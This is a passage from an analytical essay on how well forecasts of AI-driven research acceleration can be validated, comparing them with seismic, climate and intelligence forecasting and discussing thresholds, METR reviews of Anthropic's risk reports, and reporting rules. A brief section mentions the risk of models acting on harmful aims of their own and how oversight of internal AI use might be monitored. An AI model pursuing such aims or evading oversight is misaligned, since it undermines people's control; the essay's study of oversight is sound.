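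In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated, though slightly too cautious. This is encouraging for expert judgement, but the analysts were forecasting politics and security, where they had plenty of past cases.

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how violently the ground might shake once in 10,000 years. In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States gave very different answers for the same plants. A single expert with extreme views had pulled up the average in one of them. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee concluded in 1997 that many of the difficulties came from how such studies questioned experts and combined their answers, rather than from the seismology. It recommended structured elicitation, in which experts examine the same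 data, challenge each other's interpretations in workshops and give reasons for their estimates, while a separate panel reviews the process. The final range should cover the views that informed specialists could defend, including specialists who didn't take part.

The mathematician Roger Cooke goes further and tests the experts by mixing in questions whose answers he knows but they don't. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert would miss about once on average, and would miss five or more times in only about one in 600 such tests. An expert who misses five therefore gets almost no weight. Cooke also rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range can contain the true answer without being useful. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*, compared this weighting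 with a plain average on held-back test questions from 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of them.

AI researchers could answer test questions too, such as how much a new model will speed up a given piece of code. But their scores would help only if accuracy on the test questions carried over to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, so nobody knows which experts' forecasts of an intelligence explosion deserve more weight.

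Good elicitation can also produce absurd results when analysts extrapolate too far from it. In the 1990s, experts assessed earthquake hazard at Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. When analysts extended the curves to events expected once in 100 million years, they got ground accelerations of more than ten times gravity, probably more than the rock could transmit, because the formulas had no upper limit. Researchers could check the results independently against precariously balanced boulders nearby, which had stood for thousands of years. The AI 2027 curve that reached an infinite time horizon had a similar fault, but AI forecasters have no comparable independent check.

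### Climate: a failed audit and a good record

Climate scientists face a problem more like that of AI forecasters. They forecast decades ahead for a single planet, under conditions with no close precedent, and their forecasts bear on expensive decisions.

In 2007 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong published *Global Warming: Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts*, which audited the IPCC's latest report against 140 principles of good forecasting. Most of the principles came from research on business, economics and human behaviour. The IPCC's chapter on climate models gave them enough information to judge 89 principles, and they found that the procedures broke 72 of those. They concluded that the forecasts were just "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics" and that a claim of future warming deserved no more belief than a claim of cooling.

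Climate forecasts have done well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming without adjustment. Another four were consistent after adjusting for differences between the modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate and what actually occurred.

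To make that allowance, they compared the warming with its cause:

response = F × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, and ΔF is the change in forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicts 0.3°C of warming a decade on the assumption that forcing will rise by 0.6 watts, but forcing rises by 0.4 watts and the world warms by 0.2°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the response, F × ΔT/ΔF, is 1.85°C in both cases, so the error came from the assumed emissions rather than from how the model represents the climate. A well-known projection that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 had a similar error. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because it assumed too much growth in methane and in industrial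 gases that a treaty later restricted.

In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), Green, Armstrong and Willie Soon applied an IPCC projection of 0.03°C of warming a year to the years from 1851 to 1975. Its errors were more than seven times those of a forecast of no change. But the IPCC had made that projection for a world with fast-growing emissions, so the test doesn't show how accurate it is under the conditions it assumed. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by less than 0.4 parts per million a year over the test period, compared with nearly 2 a year between 1992 and 2008.

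The audit was still useful, because it is reasonable in any field to ask for a simple baseline, clear documentation and outside reviewers. But Green and Armstrong were wrong to treat poor marks for procedure as if they invalidated the physics. Poor documentation gives outsiders less reason to trust a forecast, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast equally likely. Forecasts that follow good procedures can also fail, as at Parkfield, where Bakun and Lindh followed better procedures than most forecasters do and still missed by over a decade.

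The 17 projections are far from 17 independent successes, because they all concerned Earth's average temperature and many used related models. A good record on average temperature is also weak evidence that models can predict, for example, rainfall in a particular country.

The record is impressive because some of the forecasts went against the trend. By 1970 the world had shown no clear warming for about thirty years, so extending the recent trend would have meant predicting little change. In 1972 John Sawyer of the UK's Meteorological Office predicted 0.6°C of warming by 2000 from the expected rise in carbon dioxide. The world warmed by about 0.5°C. Climate scientists also found ways to test the mechanism early. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, Hansen and colleagues predicted that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did so roughly on schedule.

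Sawyer's prediction is the best precedent for the claim that AI will speed up its own development, because he used a mechanism to correctly predict a change in a trend before it appeared in the data. Anyone who dismisses the claim about AI because it departs from past growth would have dismissed Sawyer's prediction for the same reason.

But the climate precedent sets a high standard. Physicists had measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat long before anyone used those measurements in a forecast. Uncertainty is also less of a problem in a climate forecast. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The top of that range is three times the bottom, but both ends mean warming. The published ranges for r, the returns to research effort, include values on both sides of 1, so they leave open whether AI progress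 would accelerate or fade.

### An audit of three AI forecasts

The table applies the main standards from these fields to three kinds of AI forecast: the AI Futures Model, the extension of METR's time horizon trend, and the calibration of the self-improvement loop.

| Standard | AI Futures Model | Extending time horizons | Calibration by Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | Yes, but hard to observe | Yes for the test, no for what it means at work | Yes, but hard to observe |
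| Open data and code | Public model, with some private information behind the inputs | Public results, some private tasks | Public formula, missing company data |
| Stated uncertainty | Full probability ranges | Ranges for each AI system, none for the choice of trend | In words, with single values in the calculation |
| Hindcast | The earlier AI 2027 model failed one | Possible, but depends on the starting year | None |
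| Prospective score | A bad miss on the speed-up by November 2026 | Good for the recent trend, poor for the long-run one | None, since it gives no date or probability |
| Independent review | Public criticism, mostly after publication | Several reanalyses by outsiders | Comments from other researchers |
| Tested mechanism | Only in part | None | Tested in other industries, not for AI |

None of the three would satisfy a climate scientist. Extending time horizons has the best score, and it also makes the most modest claim.

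That method's weakest point is that nobody has a good explanation of why the horizon grows exponentially. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the horizons for 50% and 80% success grow at nearly the same rate, even though 80% demands much more reliability. In METR's formula, this happens whenever the success curve keeps the same steepness, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% one, but nobody knows why the steepness should stay the same as models improve.

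Without knowing the mechanism behind a trend, forecasters have to guess how long it will last. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. The faster growth in time horizons began around 2024, so by this rule it would probably last until about 2029. The rule is sensible as a rough limit, but in 2004 it would have implied at least another decade of rapid growth in processor clock speeds, which instead levelled off.

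The measurements also change after forecasters have used them. In early 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. A correction of that size hardly changes a forecast date, but it could decide whether a close forecast counts as a success. CSEP avoids such disputes by agreeing beforehand on the earthquake catalogue used to score forecasts.

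The AI Futures Model does better than most AI forecasts on disclosure. Readers can change its settings on a public website, and the AI Futures Project publishes its reasons whenever its forecast dates change, much as Directive 203 would require. However, some of the evidence behind those reasons is private. The project says that Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift partly reflects an unpublished estimate by a researcher at another organisation.

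The definition of the main outcome causes more trouble. An automated coder has arrived when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so the forecasters could argue about whether the date had passed. Since August 2026 their forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption is reasonable because nobody can easily predict what governments will do. But if 2030 arrived without an automated coder, and a new law had delayed two data centers by six months, it would be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or its assumption hadn't been met. Climate modellers publish the forcing they assumed, so others can check it against the real figure. The AI Futures Project could similarly state how much compute its forecast assumes in each year.

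Any model of self-improvement is difficult to test on past data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 and forecasts that AI will automate 99% of AI research by late 2032 (median estimate). Kwa says testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because automation is the main effect in the model and AI automated very little research before 2025.

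Running a forecasting model backwards couldn't confirm that it is right, but might expose a mistake. titotal found an error in the AI 2027 model by running it backwards to 2022. Anyone who builds a model of this kind can do the same check.

Kwa also found that in the AI Futures Model, the parameter that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He left this kind of growth out of his own model and still concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But these models share many assumptions about compute and software, and the exception for progress hitting a wall covers most of what sceptics expect. Agreement between untested models is much weaker evidence than the COVID-19 teams' combined forecast, which earned trust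 because someone scored it every week.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is the most candid of the three. They say they have "almost no evidence" for how strongly better AI raises research effort, so they calculate how strong the effect would have to be to reach the threshold. They also express the threshold as something a company could measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so in their model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer system made its research 15% more productive. If Anthropic ran that test, the weakest part of the calibration would be based on a measurement.

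AI forecasters could copy much of the COVID-19 hub within a few months. Each quarter, teams would submit ranges for a fixed list of quantities, such as research uplift at a named company and scores on private tests kept by outsiders. Someone not competing would score the forecasts against a trend line extended from recent data. This would mostly test short-range forecasts, but even those rarely get a fair comparison.

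### Is the least bad model good enough?

Some people think this kind of audit is too demanding for AI forecasts. The argument became public in June 2025, after titotal criticized the AI 2027 timelines model.

As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before anyone makes decisions with it, and found that AI 2027's model had neither. titotal is fine with rough models as an intellectual exercise, but complained that the AI 2027 team had presented one as rigorous research, attached it to a gripping story and promoted it so widely that people were changing their life plans because of it.

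Eli Lifland, replying under the critique, agreed that more validation would be better but said it wasn't feasible for a model that included all the important factors. He called the model the "least bad" one available and said the team published it so that readers could see where its dates came from and other people could criticise the model or build a better one. The team also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

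The first reason is a good one, since titotal could find the errors only because the team had published its code. A forecaster who just announces "2027" gives critics nothing to examine. But a published model shows where a date came from only if the model produced the date. One reader argued that the team had done something closer to the reverse, starting with reasons to expect powerful AI soon and using the model to check that its story was plausible. Another pointed out that a forecast by thoughtful people who found curves to match their intuitions is a different kind of evidence from a plain extrapolation. Both can be useful, but readers need to know which one they're getting, and Directive 203 would require an analyst to tell them.

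Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks titotal is right about many details but applies the wrong standard. Mowshowitz argues that no forecast involving human behaviour will be as accurate as physics, but people still have to make decisions. If they ignore an imperfect model, they will rely on a guess or a vague impression, which is usually worse. Mowshowitz accepts that a model must reach some minimum quality to be useful, and thinks AI 2027's does.

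Other fields partly support this. Regulators approve nuclear plants using estimates of earthquake risk that nobody can validate directly, so decision-makers don't always wait for the evidence that titotal wants. But those estimates first go through years of structured argument and independent review. titotal also asked for either a strong justification or a match with data. Physicists usually want more than that, and seismologists and epidemiologists try to meet the same standard. An imperfect model can also be worse than a vague impression, because if it gives a narrow range for bad reasons, someone who would otherwise have said "I don't know" may end up with a worse forecast.

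The economist Tyler Cowen had taken the episode as proof that claims about AI risk need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that the critique was the peer review, and that it had worked. It had worked in the sense that the team corrected its errors within weeks, faster than most journals would have. But as a reader commented, formal review normally comes before publication, and most people who would ever read AI 2027 had already read it. Its website had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts of the scenario, but the flaws in the timelines model remained until an outsider ran the code.

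The reader also listed registered methods, conflict-of-interest statements and proper version control among the things a public argument doesn't provide. These don't require a journal. A team could pay two sceptical outsiders to spend a month looking for flaws in its model before release, and publish their report alongside it.

Saks (2026) argues in *The Validation Crisis* that forecasts of advanced AI make a mistake that financial traders learned, at great expense, to avoid. Saks builds automated trading systems and kept finding strategies that would have made a fortune on past data but were not profitable in proper tests. This happened because so many strategies were tried. If a trader tries 20 worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A trader who reports only the winner will be far too confident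 in it.

AI forecasters make similar choices when they pick a starting year, a curve and a threshold. Saks notes that Davidson's takeoff model has about 70 parameters and that nobody has fully explored their combinations. The remedy is to test a forecast using only what its author knew when publishing it, and to widen its range according to how many alternatives the author could have tried.

Forecasters should adopt the first half of that remedy, but the second half is harder to justify. Finance formulas assume that one period resembles the next, which isn't true of AI progress, and they require the number of attempts, which forecasters seldom record. Saks acknowledges both problems. Markets also differ from technology because traders tend to eliminate a profitable pattern by trading on it, while chips keep improving after people notice the trend. Past tests on technology costs found that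 simple extrapolation worked fairly well.

Saks's own test suggests that the number of attempts isn't the main problem. Before doing the calculation, Saks publicly predicted that the method would widen the range of one well-known forecast, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was only 1.285, which turns a ten-year range into one of about 13 years. Saks reported the failed prediction prominently, which few forecasters in this debate have done. By comparison, titotal's six curves gave dates ranging from mid-2026 to never. A forecaster could correct for every curve they tried and still have left out the right one.

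Publishing the least bad model is therefore reasonable, as long as its weaknesses are as easy to find as the dates it forecasts. Whether it is good enough to use depends on which of its claims someone wants to rely on.

### The closest match for each claim

The claim that chips, spending and methods will grow at a steady rate most resembles the claims made in technology-cost forecasting, where researchers have tested simple trends on thousands of past cases. Spending is the exception, because investors react to news much as people do in an epidemic. Forecasters should therefore meet the standards of both technology-cost and epidemic forecasting by testing the trend on past data and frequently scoring their forecasts against a baseline. New data arrive every quarter, so they have no good excuse for not doing this.

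The claim that more input gives more ability most resembles a climate forecast. Ability responds to compute somewhat as temperature responds to radiative forcing, so forecasters can score the response separately from the input. Suppose someone predicts that compute will grow fivefold in a year and that each tenfold increase adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Leaving aside gains from better methods, the index should then rise by 10.5 points. If compute grows only 2.5-fold and the index rises by 6 points, the predicted rise was wrong, but the index still responded to compute as predicted. This scoring is fair only if the forecaster stated the relationship in advance and still counts the one-year prediction as a miss. The comparison is limited because scaling laws are fitted curves, without the independent physics that supports climate models.

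Intelligence analysis is the best comparison for claims that AI will cross a threshold of ability at some date, because analysts often have to estimate when a secretive programme will reach some capability. On 20 September 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets had already tested one three weeks before. Outsiders who study AI companies also work with partial data about secret projects, and are unsure what the last step requires. They should define the threshold so that others can recognise it, say which inputs are guesses, and give a range of dates wide enough to include the possibility that AI has already crossed it.

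The claim that AI will speed up its own development most resembles an estimate of earthquake hazard at a nuclear plant. Both concern rare or unprecedented events, can't wait for a track record, and depend on how specialists interpret a few measurements. Hazard analysts have better evidence, though, because they can study records of many smaller earthquakes, while AI researchers have only early data from one possible acceleration.

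Nobody has yet put this fourth claim through the kind of structured elicitation used for nuclear plants. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A proper version would give outside critics and experts from several companies the same confidential data, add test questions with known answers, and have an independent panel publish the full range of the experts' and critics' estimates. This would show whether people who have seen the same evidence still disagree about r, though not whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

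## How much evidence is enough to act on?

If a panel of experts studied the same confidential data and still disagreed about r, governments and companies would have to decide what to do anyway. How much evidence they need depends on the decision. Asking AI companies for a quarterly report takes far less evidence to justify than stopping them from training new models, even though both measures address the same danger.

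### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs 1 and has a 20% chance of preventing a loss of 100 if the feared event comes. If the event has probability p, the expected benefit is p × 0.2 × 100, or 20p, which exceeds the cost whenever p is above 5%. With a cost C, a loss L and a chance e that the measure works, the break-even probability is

p* = C/(e × L)

The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. The experts would therefore disagree about a measure that is worth its cost only if that chance is above 5%. If the measure cost a hundredth as much, it would be worth its cost at any chance above 0.05%, and even someone who says 0.25% should support it.

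Evidence about whether the measure would work matters as much as evidence about whether the event will happen. If the measure's chance of working is 10% instead of 20%, the break-even probability of the event doubles, just as it would if the measure's cost doubled. But most of the debate about AI forecasts is about the probability of the event (p), and very little is about the chance that the measure works (e).

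A measure can also do harm whether or not the event comes, for example by protecting the largest companies from competition. If that damage is worth 2, the measure's total cost is 3 and the break-even probability rises to 15%. A measure that makes the event itself worse is harder to justify. A pause by one developer could have this effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of preventing the loss and a 10% chance of doubling it. The expected benefit falls to 10p, and the break-even probability is 10%. If the two chances were equal, no probability of the event would be high enough to justify the pause.

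### Acting now or waiting

A measure can pass this test and still be premature, because better data might arrive soon. Suppose the event has a 10% chance of happening, and researchers will know for certain in a year whether it will. Acting now has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. Waiting means taking the measure only if it turns out to be necessary, which is worth 0.1 × (20 − 1) = 1.9. Waiting is better if the measure would still work in a year, but by then the event might have happened or grown too far. If the chance of being too late is w, waiting is worth 1.9 × (1 − w), which is less than 1 when w is above about 47%.

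The answer changes if we can cancel the measure. Suppose it costs 0.1 a year for ten years, and we can drop it after the first year if the data show it's unnecessary. Then acting now wastes at most 0.1, and its expected value rises to 1.81. The table shows when waiting is better.

| Chance that the event is coming | Can we cancel the measure after a year? | Waiting is better if the chance of being too late is below |
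|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 47% |
| 10% | Yes | 5% |
| 40% | No | 8% |
| 40% | Yes | 1% |

Real studies rarely give a certain answer, so waiting is usually less attractive than it appears here. A duty to report data is close to the "yes" rows, because a government can easily drop it. A one-year pause is harder to place, because a government can lift it but can't recover the lost time. People also disagree about w. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 thinks a one-year study may well finish too late, while someone who expects this in the 2040s thinks there is time for several.

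### Very small probabilities

The formula gives strange results when the loss is enormous. If the loss is a billion instead of 100, the measure breaks even at a probability of 1 in 200 million. Nobody can tell a risk of that size from one a hundred times smaller, so the decision depends on a number no evidence could support.

Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you find the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. But a second stranger could threaten to kill just as many people if you do pay. At probabilities this small, we usually can't tell whether a measure helps or hurts.

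Ignoring every probability below some cutoff doesn't work well. Ten thousand independent risks of one in a million add up to about a 1% chance that at least one happens, but a cutoff of one in 100,000 would discard them all.

The case for preparing for faster AI progress doesn't rely on huge stakes to offset a tiny probability. Even the median superforecaster in METR's 2025 study gave an 8% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, so critics can't dismiss the whole subject as Pascal's mugging. But the charge does apply to anyone who tries to make up for a weak argument that progress will speed up by claiming higher stakes.

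### Evidence-based policy

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave them unprepared or without any measure that still works.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also pointed out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argued that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 ways for governments to do this.

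The tobacco comparison has limits. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years. Nobody has comparable data on an intelligence explosion, so people who ask for more evidence are often pointing to a real gap.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defended the evidence-based approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, but they didn't recommend waiting for evidence to appear. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues want much of this too. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what governments should do before the evidence arrives.

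In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) try to make the question of how much evidence is enough less important. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities do. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

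Resilience is useful in more than one future. Suppose better computer security costs 1 unit of money and cuts the damage from any AI-assisted attack by 20%. If there is a 50% chance of ordinary AI-assisted attacks that would cost 20 units, the security saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 units on average, so it is worth buying even for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible.

But resilience may fail against a biological attack, the case that worries people most. Chan and colleagues note that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. If AI sped up the design of both, the attacker would gain more than the defender. This could happen even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that most organisations will change slowly, because an attacker doesn't need them to change.

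### A threshold fixed in advance

One way to handle the dilemma is to decide beforehand what evidence will trigger which response. Several AI companies have done this in their safety policies, and their thresholds work as evidence standards. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", three things are true:

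- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation is a substantial cause.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic defines "twice" as two years of normal progress in one year, which is stricter than doubling researchers' productivity. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and at twice the pace it would grow 81-fold.

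The standard for the cause is sensibly low. Both insiders and outsiders find it hard to separate the effects of AI, extra chips and new staff, so a company that waited for proof might never respond. The standard for the pace is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't say how confident it has to be that the pace has doubled. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace corresponds to 65-fold growth in the same example, and existing measurements can't reliably distinguish that from the 81-fold growth that a doubled pace would produce. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled.

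Whether a 40% chance is enough to act on depends on what crossing the threshold leads to. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, attempt ambitious security research, and have an outside expert review its risk reports. A 40% chance should be more than enough to trigger these measures, because they are less disruptive than a pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

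Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's baseline was the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and progress over some three generations may have been faster. The third condition is also a forecast, so the measured pace alone can't confirm it.

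A threshold set in advance is useful only if it stays fixed. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. The chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust".

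Some flexibility is reasonable, since a test written in 2024 would be nearly useless now. Anthropic could keep that flexibility and still let outsiders check the result by scoring each model against both the old and new thresholds.

### METR's reviews

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR found in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

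Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which can't rule out a probability of 5% or even 40%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

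Five of the 16 employees surveyed first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of the conversations, but following up only on the worrying answers can still bias a survey. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

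METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's report tried to rule out full automation of research, when progress could speed up enormously before that. For example, AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. The acceleration test in the July policy covers this case.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. Evidence from public use doesn't exist for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company described such a model in August, and that it appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best public one.

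METR assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both conclusions can be true, because a useful warning has to come before the danger. But Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, so it gave readers no warning that the models might already have crossed the threshold.

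A separate part of the August report covered the risk that models might act on harmful aims of their own, and Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new estimate, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so a company that relies on it needs a replacement ready.

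### Who should have to show what?

Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably put the burden of evidence on whoever wants a restriction, but outsiders can't meet that burden when a company holds the data. It makes more sense to split the burden by requiring the company to produce the data, since only it can, and the government to justify any restriction based on that data.

Anthropic doesn't have to publish all of its evidence. If it is right that the redacted parts could help its rivals, publishing them could speed up the AI progress that worries people. The public mainly needs the estimated pace with a range, the exact definition of the threshold and a statement of whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Reviewers need the underlying data, but they may still disagree about what it shows, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

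The reviewer's independence matters as much as access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May and October reviews. It didn't use that right, and it redacted nothing, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften their criticism without being asked. METR's terms had improved by November. Anthropic goes further for the full reviews promised in its policy. Those reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they can publish anything except confidential information.

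All of this is still voluntary. Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. A subpoena would override the company's veto, but it would produce only a single batch of documents, which wouldn't show how the pace changes from one quarter to the next. Legislators would also need experts to interpret the documents.

### Mandatory reports and outside evaluators

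Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular, standardised reports to regulators and outside auditors. They argue that existing mandatory rules either don't adequately cover AI systems used inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Their proposed reports would cover three subjects:

| Subject | Examples of what companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely an intelligence explosion is | Research spending on people, experiments and AI workers; how far chips, data and slow experiments limit progress |
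| Whether one has begun | The share of research done by AI; growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Whether people remain in control | Who approves wider internal use of AI; how staff oversee it; incidents |

The data in the first row would help sceptics as much as supporters. If r is well below 1, regular data would be the quickest way to show it.

Companies would have to report to the government frequently. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A company that reported every March would have reported 1%, and its next report would have come seven months after the share reached 26%.

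A common objection is that companies will learn to game whatever measures they have to report. The share of code written by AI can rise without research getting faster, and a company that would face new duties if its estimate reached a factor of 2 has a reason to favor an estimate just below that. Auditors with access to the raw data could catch some of this, and reporting ranges instead of single numbers would leave less room for it. Another worry is that spies would target a government file on every leading company's research. Growth rates and spending shares are safer to hand over than methods, though METR's experience suggests that companies consider even some of these figures sensitive.

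Chan's co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The proposal partly avoids this problem by placing the strongest duties on companies with the most capable AI systems. But someone still has to identify those systems, and the usual tests keep becoming too easy.

Chan and colleagues also suggest measures that go beyond reports. Outside evaluators could test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as inspectors do at US nuclear plants. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. The objections to these measures are stronger than those to reports. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, and that delay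 has drawbacks too.

Delaying a new model for evaluation sets a company back more when AI is improving faster. Suppose a company starts using a new model every two months, each model makes its research 10% faster than the last, and an evaluation takes three weeks. Staff can keep using the old model in the meantime, so the company loses only about 3% of its research output. If models instead arrived every month and each made research 50% faster, the same three-week delay would reduce output by nearly a quarter. People who fear an intelligence explosion want the evaluation rule to slow it down, but the rule seriously handicaps the company if competitors abroad don't face it too, and the least careful developer could end up in front.

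That possibility is the best argument against one country alone requiring evaluations before internal use, but nobody has good evidence about how likely it is. Reporting rules don't carry the same risk, because a company can file a report without stopping work. Governments could therefore start with reports and agree in advance which results would trigger mandatory evaluation. They could also make the evaluation rule expire after two years unless legislators renew it, so that a mistake would be easier to correct.
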